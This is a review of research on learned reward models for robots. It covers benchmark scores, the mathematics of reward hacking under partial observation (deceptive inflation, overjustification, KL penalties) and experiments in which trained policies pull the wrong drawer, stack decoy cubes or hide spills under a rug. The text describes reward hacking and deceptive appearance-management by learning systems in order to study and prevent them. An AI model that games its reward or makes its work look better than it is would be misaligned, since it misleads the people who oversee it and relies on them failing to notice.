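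RoboRewardBench's main score weights each of its 23 sources equally, so 19 videos of an arm on a wheelchair count as much as 1,000 RoboArena trials. If every video counted equally, RoboReward 8B's error in January would have been about 0.70 instead of 0.665, and GPT-5 mini's about 0.76 instead of 0.691. Neither weighting matches the mix of attempts that a robot would produce in a kitchen.

Leng and colleagues found that a model with a good average score can still miss failures. They had models label each half-second step in 40 recordings of two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or a failure. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model on RoboRewardBench, found none of the failures. It was almost as good as Flora-Rewarder at detecting bad actions in general, so it may have been labelling failures as suboptimal. In one example it described a part falling but did not label this a failure. Flora-Rewarder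 found 53 percent of the failures, but also labelled about 11 percent of normal steps as failures. It had been trained on labels of the same kind, which probably helped.

### What the camera had to show

The videos in these tests come from human operators and from policies that were not trained to maximize the tested model's scores. They show the mistakes those people and policies made, not the ones a robot would learn by training on the model's scores. Low error on recorded video is therefore evidence that a model can sort existing footage or monitor a robot that isn't learning from the model's scores. It is weaker evidence that the model would be safe to use as a reward.

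The tasks also make the tests easier than housework. Most of RoboRewardBench consists of short jobs such as picking up an object, opening a drawer or stacking cups. Its scale rates only the final state, so a robot that took an hour to wipe a counter clean could still get a 5. Zhang and colleagues recommend also testing whether a model can detect when a video shows too little to judge progress, since a confident guess may be unsafe even if the average error is low.

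RoboRewardBench largely excludes such videos because its automatic check was instructed to reject any example that didn't show the details needed to judge success. This is sensible for a test that needs reliable labels, but it removes the cases in which partial observability matters most. Reward models can also have trouble when the result is visible only briefly. In one task from Memmel and colleagues, a robot presses the Enter key, and the only sign of success is a small change on a screen that no longer shows in the last frame. Robometer gave a successful press and a near miss almost the same score.

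A test of a reward model for a counter-wiping robot would need a true score from something other than the video, such as a swab of the counter after each recorded attempt.

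## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect reward

Researchers can use mathematics to predict what happens once a robot trains on a flawed reward, which they cannot do by testing the reward on recorded video. They can also show that a failure comes from how the reward works rather than from one badly trained network.

In the formulas below, π is a policy and J(π) is its true value, which is the average reward it would earn over many runs if the reward measured the objective perfectly. No household has such a reward, but the proofs need one for comparison.

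### A reward for a robot that sees only part of the room

The theory of partial observability gives a formula for the reward that Amodei and colleagues say always exists in principle, one based only on the robot's actions and observations. It is the average of the true reward over all the states the room might be in:

reward for history *h* = sum over all states *s* of P(*s* | *h*) × R(*s*)

The history *h* lists every observation and action so far, P(*s* | *h*) is the probability that the room is in state *s* given that history, and R(*s*) is the true reward in that state. Over many runs, this reward has the same average total as the true reward, whatever policy the robot follows.

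Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, and the camera has just shown a spill. If the robot switches its camera off, the probability that the floor is clean stays at 0, and so does the reward. If it then mops with the camera off, and mopping removes a spill 80 percent of the time, the reward rises to 0.8. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes would get the full reward as soon as it switched the camera off.

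The probabilities are hard to compute. Designers have to know how often each action succeeds and how often the camera errs, then combine these for every history. With two possible camera readings and three actions, a run of 20 steps has 6²⁰ possible histories, about 3.7 quadrillion. A program can instead update a probability for each state of the room at every step, but a floor of 64 by 64 squares, each clean or dirty, has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Designers therefore have to approximate, and training can produce behaviour that exploits the errors in the approximation.

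### When the rater sees only a photograph

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse training on comparisons by human raters who see only part of each run and guess the rest. They show that this training favours the policy that looks best to the raters. If another policy is actually better, the robot either makes its work look better than it is or gives up real value to make its good work visible.

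With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns what each run appears to be worth:

apparent value of run *x* = sum over all runs *y* of B(*y* | what the rater sees of *x*) × G(*y*)

G(*y*) is the true value of run *y*, and B is the probability the rater gives to *y* after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a robot can either mop up a spill or slide the rug over it, and the rater sees one photograph of the floor afterwards. A clean floor is worth 10 points to the household, a visible smear 0, and a hidden spill −10, because it soaks into the boards. Mopping works nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves a smear. The true value of mopping is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and sliding the rug has a true value of −10.

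The rater suspects that 10 percent of spotless photographs hide a spill, so a spotless photograph appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. Sliding the rug over the spill always produces a spotless photograph and earns 8. Mopping produces one nine times out of ten and earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so training on this reward teaches the robot to cover spills with the rug.

A more suspicious rater would change the result. If *q* is the probability that a spotless photograph hides a spill, and a hidden spill is *d* points worse than a visible one, the rug earns more than the mop whenever

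*q* < 10 ÷ (10 + *d*)

Here *d* is 10, so the rater would have to suspect a hidden spill in more than half of all spotless photographs before mopping earned more than hiding the spill. If the household minded a hidden spill no more than a visible one, *d* would be 0, and hiding it would earn more unless the rater was certain that a spill had been hidden. Lang and colleagues derive a threshold of the same form for a software assistant that can suppress error messages, and in their small simulation the assistant's behaviour switched where the formula predicted.

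They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates it by more than they overestimate the best one. In the example, the rater overestimates the rug by 18 points and never overestimates mopping. The definition refers only to the rater's errors, so it applies whether or not the robot has anything like an intention to deceive.

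The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimates but has a lower true value. Suppose the robot can also film itself mopping, slowly and from several angles. The film removes all doubt about the result, but the delay lowers the value to the household by 3 points.

| What the robot does | True value | Apparent value if *q* is 10% | Apparent value if *q* is 40% |
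|---|---|---|---|
| Mops | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Slides the rug over the spill | −10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mops and films it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot learns to use the rug from a trusting rater's feedback and to make films from a suspicious rater's. Plain mopping is the best option, but with these numbers no level of suspicion makes it look best.

Lang and colleagues' general theorem assumes that the same state always looks the same to the rater. Under that assumption, they prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to the rater.

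A training program that knew the rater's suspicions could only partly correct for them. With *q* at 10 percent, suppose the rater's choices between photographs show that a spotless one is worth 8. The household might value a clean floor at 10 and a hidden spill at −10 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8), or it might value both at 8 (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 8). More photographs would not distinguish the two households. In four toy cases where ordinary training missed the best policy, a program that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues consider one of those successes luck.

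The problem would disappear if the rater knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that this robot always hides dirt under the rug would value its spotless photographs at −10. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that an occasional look under the rug helps by showing the rater what the robot tends to do.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

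A proxy might also be safe because its mistakes never change the ranking of policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) find that if a robot may use any policy, including random ones, the only completely safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The paper is another version of the one with the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

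They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never has a lower true score. A proxy that rounds the rooms to equal values can still be unhackable, for example when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it scores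 cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the two are worth only 2.5 together.

These safe cases vanish when the robot can act at random. Return to the house where each room is worth 1 point and the proxy ignores the kitchen:

| Policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

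The reason is that both scores are weighted sums of the same frequencies:

J(π) = sum over states *s* and actions *a* of R(*s*, *a*) × F(*s*, *a*)

F(*s*, *a*) measures how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting less. If the proxy weights the actions in different proportions from the true reward, and the frequencies can vary freely, some small change to the policy will raise the total proxy reward and lower the total true reward. A robot that only cleans whole rooms can't make small changes, so for some simplified proxies, no change available to it raises the proxy total while lowering the true one.

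The strict result still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness, because both groups leave room for small adjustments. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness to discover new actions, so the strict result usually applies to a robot that is still learning.

The definition is very strict, however. The two policies in the table make the proxy hackable, but a robot trained on it would probably clean the attic and bedroom every time, which is worth at least 2 points. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

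*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and training on it must make the true value lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. This definition is also closer to what a household would complain about, but it can miss a robot that learns to hide some of the spills while still improving on its starting policy.

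### A small average error and a bad policy

Learned rewards raise a further problem, which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) addresses. As *CriticHack* summarises the result, a low prediction error does not guarantee low *regret* after optimisation. Regret is the true value a robot loses by following its trained policy instead of the best one:

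error = sum over behaviours *x* of D(*x*) × |predicted reward − true reward|

regret = J(best policy) − J(trained policy)

D(*x*) is the share of the data that shows behaviour *x*. The error therefore depends on how common each behaviour is in the data, while the regret depends on what the robot does after training.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 videos, one of which shows a robot sliding a rug over a spill. The model gives that video 1 instead of 0 and scores the others correctly. The best of the others show a slightly streaky floor and score 0.9. The model's average error is 0.001, but a policy that maximises this reward will slide the rug over the spill every time. The policy's regret is therefore 0.9, and the model scores every one of its runs incorrectly.

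A low average error does limit the error on any one behaviour, which can be no larger than the average error divided by that behaviour's share of the data. With an average error of 0.001, a behaviour that makes up 10 percent of the videos can be off by at most 0.01, but one that makes up 0.1 percent can be off by 1, which is the whole scale. Adding videos of rug-sliding would tighten the limit for rug-sliding, but not for the many other ways a robot can hide a spill.

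### Charging the robot for changing its behaviour

If a reward model is least reliable about rare behaviour, it makes sense to keep the robot near the behaviour it started with. A *KL penalty* does this by subtracting a charge from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The training program then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, β sets the size of the charge, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the change:

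KL(π, π₀) = sum over behaviours *x* of π(*x*) × log(π(*x*) ÷ π₀(*x*))

Here π(*x*) is the frequency of behaviour *x* under the new policy. If a robot that slid the rug in 15 percent of runs starts doing so every time, the KL is log(1 ÷ 0.15), or 1.9. If it had slid the rug in only one run out of 1,000, the KL would be 6.9.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the best policy looks like under this penalty. It multiplies each behaviour's starting frequency by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

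π*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the frequencies add up to 100 percent. Korbak and colleagues compare this to updating a belief, with the starting frequency as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose the top-scoring behaviour.

A short proof appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). With β as defined here, the quantity being maximised can be rewritten as

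β × log *Z* − β × KL(π, π*)

The policy affects only the second term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a robot initially cleans up the spill in 20 percent of runs, hides it in 15 percent and does nothing useful in 65 percent. A reward model scores these outcomes 0.64, 0.61 and 0.20, and β is 0.25. The scores for cleaning and hiding are Robometer's averages for successes and wrong-object failures in the drawer task of *CriticHack*.

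| Outcome | Start | Reward | exp(reward ÷ β) | Start × exponential | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 20% | 0.64 | 12.94 | 2.59 | 45% |
| Hidden | 15% | 0.61 | 11.47 | 1.72 | 30% |
| Nothing done | 65% | 0.20 | 2.23 | 1.45 | 25% |

The share of clean floors rises from 20 to 45 percent, and hiding roughly doubles. The reward model correctly gives cleaning the highest score, but anyone who tracks only the share of clean floors will miss the increase in hiding. Hiding grows because it mostly replaces runs in which the robot did nothing useful.

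When the penalty is large, the formula reduces to the rule that an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. *CriticHack* applies this rule to robots, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to chatbots that flatter their users. The average for all runs is 0.35 at the start, so hiding will initially become more common if its average reward is above 0.35, even if cleaning scores higher.

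The danger is different when hiding gets the top score. Suppose it scores 0.70, cleaning 0.63 and doing nothing still 0.20:

| β | Cleaned | Hidden | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | less than 0.1% |

With a moderate penalty, cleaning still becomes more common. As the penalty shrinks, hiding replaces cleaning, because even a small gap in reward becomes a large factor (exp(0.07 ÷ 0.02) is about 33). Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern from earlier experiments, in which the true reward rises for a while and then collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

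*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which calculates how much true reward is lost by using a proxy, cites a proof that aggressive optimisation inevitably lowers the true reward. That can't hold for every proxy. With the first set of scores, lowering β to 0.02 would raise cleaning to 86 percent and leave hiding at 14 percent, because cleaning has the highest score. Stronger optimisation is harmful here only if some bad behaviour scores higher than cleaning.

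### What the penalty repairs

A KL penalty protects well against mistakes about rare behaviour if the reward has a limited range and β is not too small. If rewards run from 0 to 1, training can multiply the odds of one behaviour over another by at most exp(1 ÷ β). Suppose the robot starts out sliding the rug in one run in 1,000, and this gets a perfect score while everything else scores 0. Training raises sliding the rug to about 5 percent of runs when β is 0.25, and to 96 percent when β is 0.10.

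The penalty is much weaker against bad behaviour that is already common. Increasing the rate of hiding from 15 to 30 percent takes only a modest change, and the penalty depends on the size of that change, not on the damage it does. A robot that learned from videos of people tidying in a hurry might start with many such habits.

The KL penalty can fail completely when rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. It proves that if the scores under the starting policy have heavy tails, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes.

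For example, a strange shadow might appear in one run out of a million and make the reward model output a reward of a million. If the robot learns to produce the shadow in one run out of 1,000, its average reward rises by about 1,000, but the KL is only about 0.006. The other 999 runs are unchanged, so the floors are no cleaner. A reward model that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 can't fail this way, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as one remedy.

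They also prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, reducing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. But they say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and it clearly doesn't hold in the rug example, where the reward model's error is largest on the runs that are worth least.

### Worst cases and real robots

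Most of these results describe either a worst case or an ideal optimum, and a robot in training may reach neither. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the course of training under *policy gradient*, a common method that changes the policy in small steps towards higher average reward. It proves that, even without a KL penalty, mistaken rewards for sufficiently rare behaviour hardly affect the result for a limited time. This is because a behaviour's effect on each step is proportional to its current frequency.

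The guarantee requires the total starting frequency of the wrongly scored behaviours to be no more than

2ε ÷ (Δ × exp(10*B*²*T*))

where ε is the largest acceptable difference between the policy trained on the proxy and one trained on the true reward, Δ is the largest reward error, *B* measures how strongly the policy responds to changes in its weights, and *T* is the training time. With Δ, *B* and *T* all equal to 1 and ε at 0.01, the limit is about one run in a million. Doubling the training time lowers it to about four in 100 billion. Behaviour above the limit may also be harmless, since the formula gives only a sufficient condition, but the guarantee weakens very quickly as training goes on.

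Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in a reward can help a robot learn. Suppose a robot often leaves a counter half wiped and rarely gets it clean. If half-wiped counters earn a middling reward, the robot may keep leaving them that way for a long time during training, so scoring them too low can speed up learning. This is compatible with the finding of Lee and colleagues that robots learned faster from progress scores than from a yes-or-no reward, because partial credit also helps a robot that would otherwise almost never receive a reward. Which effect is larger depends on how often the robot already succeeds.

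Shang and colleagues assume in their proof that a simple policy faces one situation and that the effect of each change on the average reward is known exactly. A real robot faces many kitchens and estimates that effect from a limited number of runs. Its network also uses the same weights for every spill, so training on one kind can change how it handles another.

The exponential formula rests on a different simplifying assumption, that training can adjust the frequency of each outcome directly. This is true of a language model, which chooses every word of its answer, but not of a robot, which chooses only its movements. If a dried stain comes off in half of all attempts whatever the robot does, the formula predicts that training will make the successful attempts more common, which is impossible. Under the formula, a behaviour that starts at 0 percent also stays there, whereas *CriticHack*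 notes that training a full robot policy creates new behaviour. The worked example also gives every run with the same outcome the same score. In reality, a few hidden spills with very high scores could dominate when β is small.

Lang and colleagues assume that the robot sees the whole state of the room and that the rater works out the average value of everything that might have happened. A household robot may not detect the spill under the rug any better than the rater does, but it can still learn to slide the rug, because training reinforces whatever came before a high reward. Real raters also get tired, overlook things and misjudge probabilities, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model.

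## Training experiments: what robots learn from a reward model

In a training experiment, researchers train a policy on a reward model's scores and then evaluate the policy another way, such as by having a person watch it or by checking a simulator's record of what moved. Each policy needs many practice attempts to train, so most of these experiments cover only a few short tasks.

### More accurate scores, better policies

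Lee and colleagues tested whether reward models that are more accurate on video produce better policies. They compared copies of one VLM saved before and at several stages of its training as a reward model. They measured each copy's error on held-out videos of simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained policies for three of these tasks on each copy's scores. The more accurate copies produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69 percent (0.83²) of the variation in success.

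This is good evidence that a fully trained reward model is better than a half-trained one. It is weaker evidence about two finished models with similar overall error, because a copy that has barely started training makes mistakes of every kind, while finished models may differ mainly in which mistakes they make. The simulated training and test videos also came from the same set of tasks, so the experiment did not test the copies in an unfamiliar kitchen.

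Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three versions of Robometer. They trained the first only on progress scores, the second also on comparisons, and the third on failed attempts as well. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the three versions had a Kendall's tau, which measures how well a model ranks attempts, of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92. The researchers then used each version to train policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs per version. Policies trained with the third version learned both tasks fastest, needing between a quarter and half as much practice as policies rewarded only for finishing.

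### A toy monkey, a drawer and a bowl

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to pull out a drawer. The arm began with a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into movements. This policy had learned from demonstrations and rarely succeeded. The training method left the network unchanged and learned which starting numbers to feed it.

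Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts. The reward at the end of each attempt came from a person, RoboReward 8B, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The researchers then tested each policy 20 times per task.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
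| Person | 75% | 90% |

On the monkey task, RoboReward's policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and Gemini's in 2, a large difference even for a small test. The gap between RoboReward and the person is less certain. On the drawer task it was only two trials, which could easily be chance. The person gave a plain yes or no, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the results in the table depend on the reward scheme as well as the judges' accuracy.

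Liang and colleagues report that Robometer led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative across three kinds of experiment. They ran 20 test trials per policy in each.

In the first experiment, a robot arm practised on a cluttered table for about 40 minutes per run. One task was to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table, and the other was a two-stage task of putting toy corn in a pot and then putting on the lid. Training for each task started from a general robot policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time. Policies trained with Robometer then succeeded in 85 percent of trials on the first task and 70 percent on the second, compared with 55 and 20 percent for those trained with RoboReward 4B. The reported advantage of 2.5 times is the average of the two tasks' ratios, 1.5 and 3.5. Over both tasks, Robometer's policies succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and RoboReward's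 in 15 of 40, a ratio of about 2.1.

The reward models also determined when an attempt had succeeded and could end. In the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 reports of success during training were wrong, often because the arm had moved some other object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them real. The policy trained with RoboReward still improved from 20 to 55 percent, so even a reward model with many false positives can be useful. But on the two-stage task, RoboReward often counted corn dropped near the pot as a success, and the policy learned to drop corn in various parts of the dish rack.

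The figure of 2.4 comes from training on a fixed set of recordings that mixed good and failed attempts at two tasks, putting bread in an oven and a bowl on a plate. The figure of 4.5 comes from using Robometer to pick useful clips out of 615 unlabelled ones, then training a policy to imitate the selected clips. This shows that Robometer can choose good examples, but the policy never trained to raise Robometer's score, so it had little chance to exploit that score. The alternatives also rarely succeeded in that test, so a few more successes would change the ratio a lot. For example, if one method succeeds nine times in 20 and another twice, the ratio is 4.5, but one more success for the second method would lower it to 3.

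### When the starting policy was better

Another team, Wu and colleagues, found smaller improvements when they tried these reward models on their own tasks. They started with a policy that succeeded in 55.6 percent of attempts at a set of simulated tasks, then trained it with several rewards. One was TOPReward, which asks a general VLM whether the robot completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

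| Reward used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' own model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Training with two of the four reward models made the robot slightly worse. But each figure comes from a single trained policy, whose success rate typically varied by one to three points between repeated tests, so the order in the middle of the table could change in another run. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which left little room for any reward model to do much better than the others.

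The best of the four was the model that had predicted elapsed time poorly on recorded video. A model can predict elapsed time poorly and still give useful rewards, so this result need not conflict with the correlation of 0.83.

Wu and colleagues also used reward model scores to choose which of its own attempts a real robot should imitate, then tested the robot 60 times on each task. When the scores came from their own model, the robot succeeded more often on all four tasks. When the scores came from a general VLM with no extra training, the robot's successes rose from 5 to 57 at pulling a tissue out of a box but fell from 28 to 11 at opening a drawer. A reward model that works well for one household chore may therefore not work for another.

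Training can also fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general VLM gave a simulated robot a yes-or-no reward for assembling a nut. The VLM often answered yes too early, so the policy learned to collect those false rewards and never solved the task.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

Researchers had built a simple version of this problem years earlier. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of games on grids of at most ten by ten squares. In each game, the learning program receives a reward, and a second score, hidden from the program, measures what the designers actually want. In one game, the program should water tomatoes, which dry out over time. It is rewarded for tomatoes that look watered, and standing on one particular square makes them all look watered to it. The hidden score counts only the tomatoes that are watered.

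Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs on their games. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score in the games where it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this, since neither program could take the hidden score into account.

The special square works like the covered camera in Amodei and colleagues' office-robot example, so the game illustrates the closed-eyes problem, which the CoastRunners boat did not. The game's designers put the trick there on purpose, so the game shows that ordinary training has no defence against such a trick, but it doesn't measure how often a real robot would find one. Anyone who can count the watered tomatoes can easily detect the trick, because the reward is high while the true result is poor.

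### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* describes a failure that is harder to notice, because the true result improves too. A simulated robot arm must open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above is already partly open. A *wrong-object failure* occurs when the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out without opening the middle one far enough.

The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and had the wrong-object failure in 14.1 percent. The researchers trained it in five separate runs of 5,040 attempts each, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. Another five runs used a ground-truth reward, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer had opened, and three used RoboReward 8B. The training was otherwise the same, and each finished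 policy faced the same 512 test attempts.

| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Ground truth | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |

With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well. With the ground-truth reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures hardly changed.

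The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, while the change in the five ground-truth runs was between -0.4 and +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. The two sets of policies had also moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the amount of change doesn't explain why the Robometer policies had more of these failures.

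The researchers also used Robometer as Liang and colleagues recommend. The robot receives a small penalty at every step, progress offsets some of it, and the robot stops once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6. Wrong-object failures still rose by 11.1 points. In related runs, Robometer's success test accepted a wrong-drawer attempt after 236 of 300 steps on average, but a real success only after 295. Under this scheme, a robot that pulled the wrong drawer could stop receiving penalties sooner.

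The team then tested the starting policy and three trained policies for each reward on a real arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulation. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy, 120 with the Robometer policies and 120 with the ground-truth policies, in random order. The robot pulled the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials with the starting policy, 10.0 percent with the ground-truth policies and 24.2 percent with the Robometer policies. Success rose from 10.8 percent with the starting policy to 20.0 percent with the ground-truth policies and 17.5 percent with the Robometer policies, which pulled the wrong drawer more often than they opened the right one.

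The gap of 14.2 points between the two rewards has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect on the real arm is clear but its size is uncertain. Because all the training was in simulation, the trials show that the bad habit carries over to a real cabinet, but they don't show what would happen if a robot trained on real video. Robometer's scores for real videos of the starting policy suggest that the problem would remain, since they averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and only 0.34 for successes.

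### How an accuracy of 0.85 hid the problem

Before training, Robometer seemed accurate on this task. Its AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The 512 attempts included 424 failures, but only 72 of them were wrong-object failures. In most of the other 352, the arm achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. The overall figure is a weighted average:

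overall AUROC = share of wrong-object failures × AUROC against them + share of other failures × AUROC against them

0.85 = 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures well (0.91), but it separated successes from wrong-object failures barely better than chance (0.54). Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall figure would still have been 0.76.

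Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. The team rescored recorded attempts with different instructions:

| Instruction | Score when the middle drawer opened | Score for wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher when the instruction named the top one. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake. The researchers recommend training reward models on examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

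Both outcomes rose, as the reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty predicts, because successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the average of 0.32 for all attempts. They replaced low-scoring failures. A second set of runs started from a policy already trained on learned rewards, and the researchers compared the same test attempts before and after further training. Of the attempts that were ordinary failures before, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

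Stronger training can make the failure obvious from the success rate alone. In another version of the experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sets of starting numbers, so training could quickly settle on the highest-scoring ones. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

### Two cubes change places

Predicting new results is more convincing evidence for an explanation than fitting known ones, so the researchers wrote down the formula's predictions for a second task before any training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which showed the decoy being stacked, and it chose between the cubes mostly by their positions on the table.

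Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, a cube's starting position affected the score more than which cube it was. The robot could stack only one cube from one position, so wrong stacks competed directly with right ones, and the prediction depended on where the decoy stood.

| Layout | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after training |
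|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, training with both near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two layouts without an increase, the robot's success rose to 88 and 84 percent. In the first layout, training with the ground-truth reward eliminated the wrong stacks that became more common with Robometer. With the same robot and reward model, swapping two cubes changed whether training worked very well or very badly.

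The third layout also shows that the formula's prediction depends on how the robot is assumed to choose. Applied separately to each decoy colour, the formula would have predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall when the decoy was nearly red. The researchers instead assumed that the robot would choose one position for both colours, and the blue decoy then shifted the predicted choice towards the target. They settled on this version before training, so the test was fair, but they had to know how the policy made its choices. That would be harder to work out for a robot moving through a whole kitchen.

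### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that designers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

Step 4 uses all attempts for comparison in the drawer task, because a wrong-object failure can replace any of them, and correct stacks in the stacking task. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can do the labelling by watching the videos.

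The check gave the right answer in all nine studies that used it, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. Nine studies is a small sample, and most used variations of the same two tasks with Robometer. Still, the check did better than overall accuracy would have, because a model with an AUROC of 0.85 failed the check.

The check's main weakness is step 2, which requires someone to know which failure to look for. A team testing a counter-wiping robot might label attempts where the robot wiped the wrong counter, but not think to label those where it spread grease into a thin film. The check also covers only behaviour that the starting policy already shows, and training can produce new behaviour. It is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models, but a model that passes may still be unsafe.

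### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model fails the check, training more gently only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made matters worse, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

Their repair changes the pictures instead of the model. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started and draws the scene again. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the robot pulled only the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, the new pictures show the robot moving its arm in front of an unchanged cabinet. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed at about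 0.6.

Training on these scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the ground-truth reward. In the stacking layout where wrong stacks had reached 69 percent, it cut them to zero and raised success from 19 to 82 percent. On the real arm, policies trained this way pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

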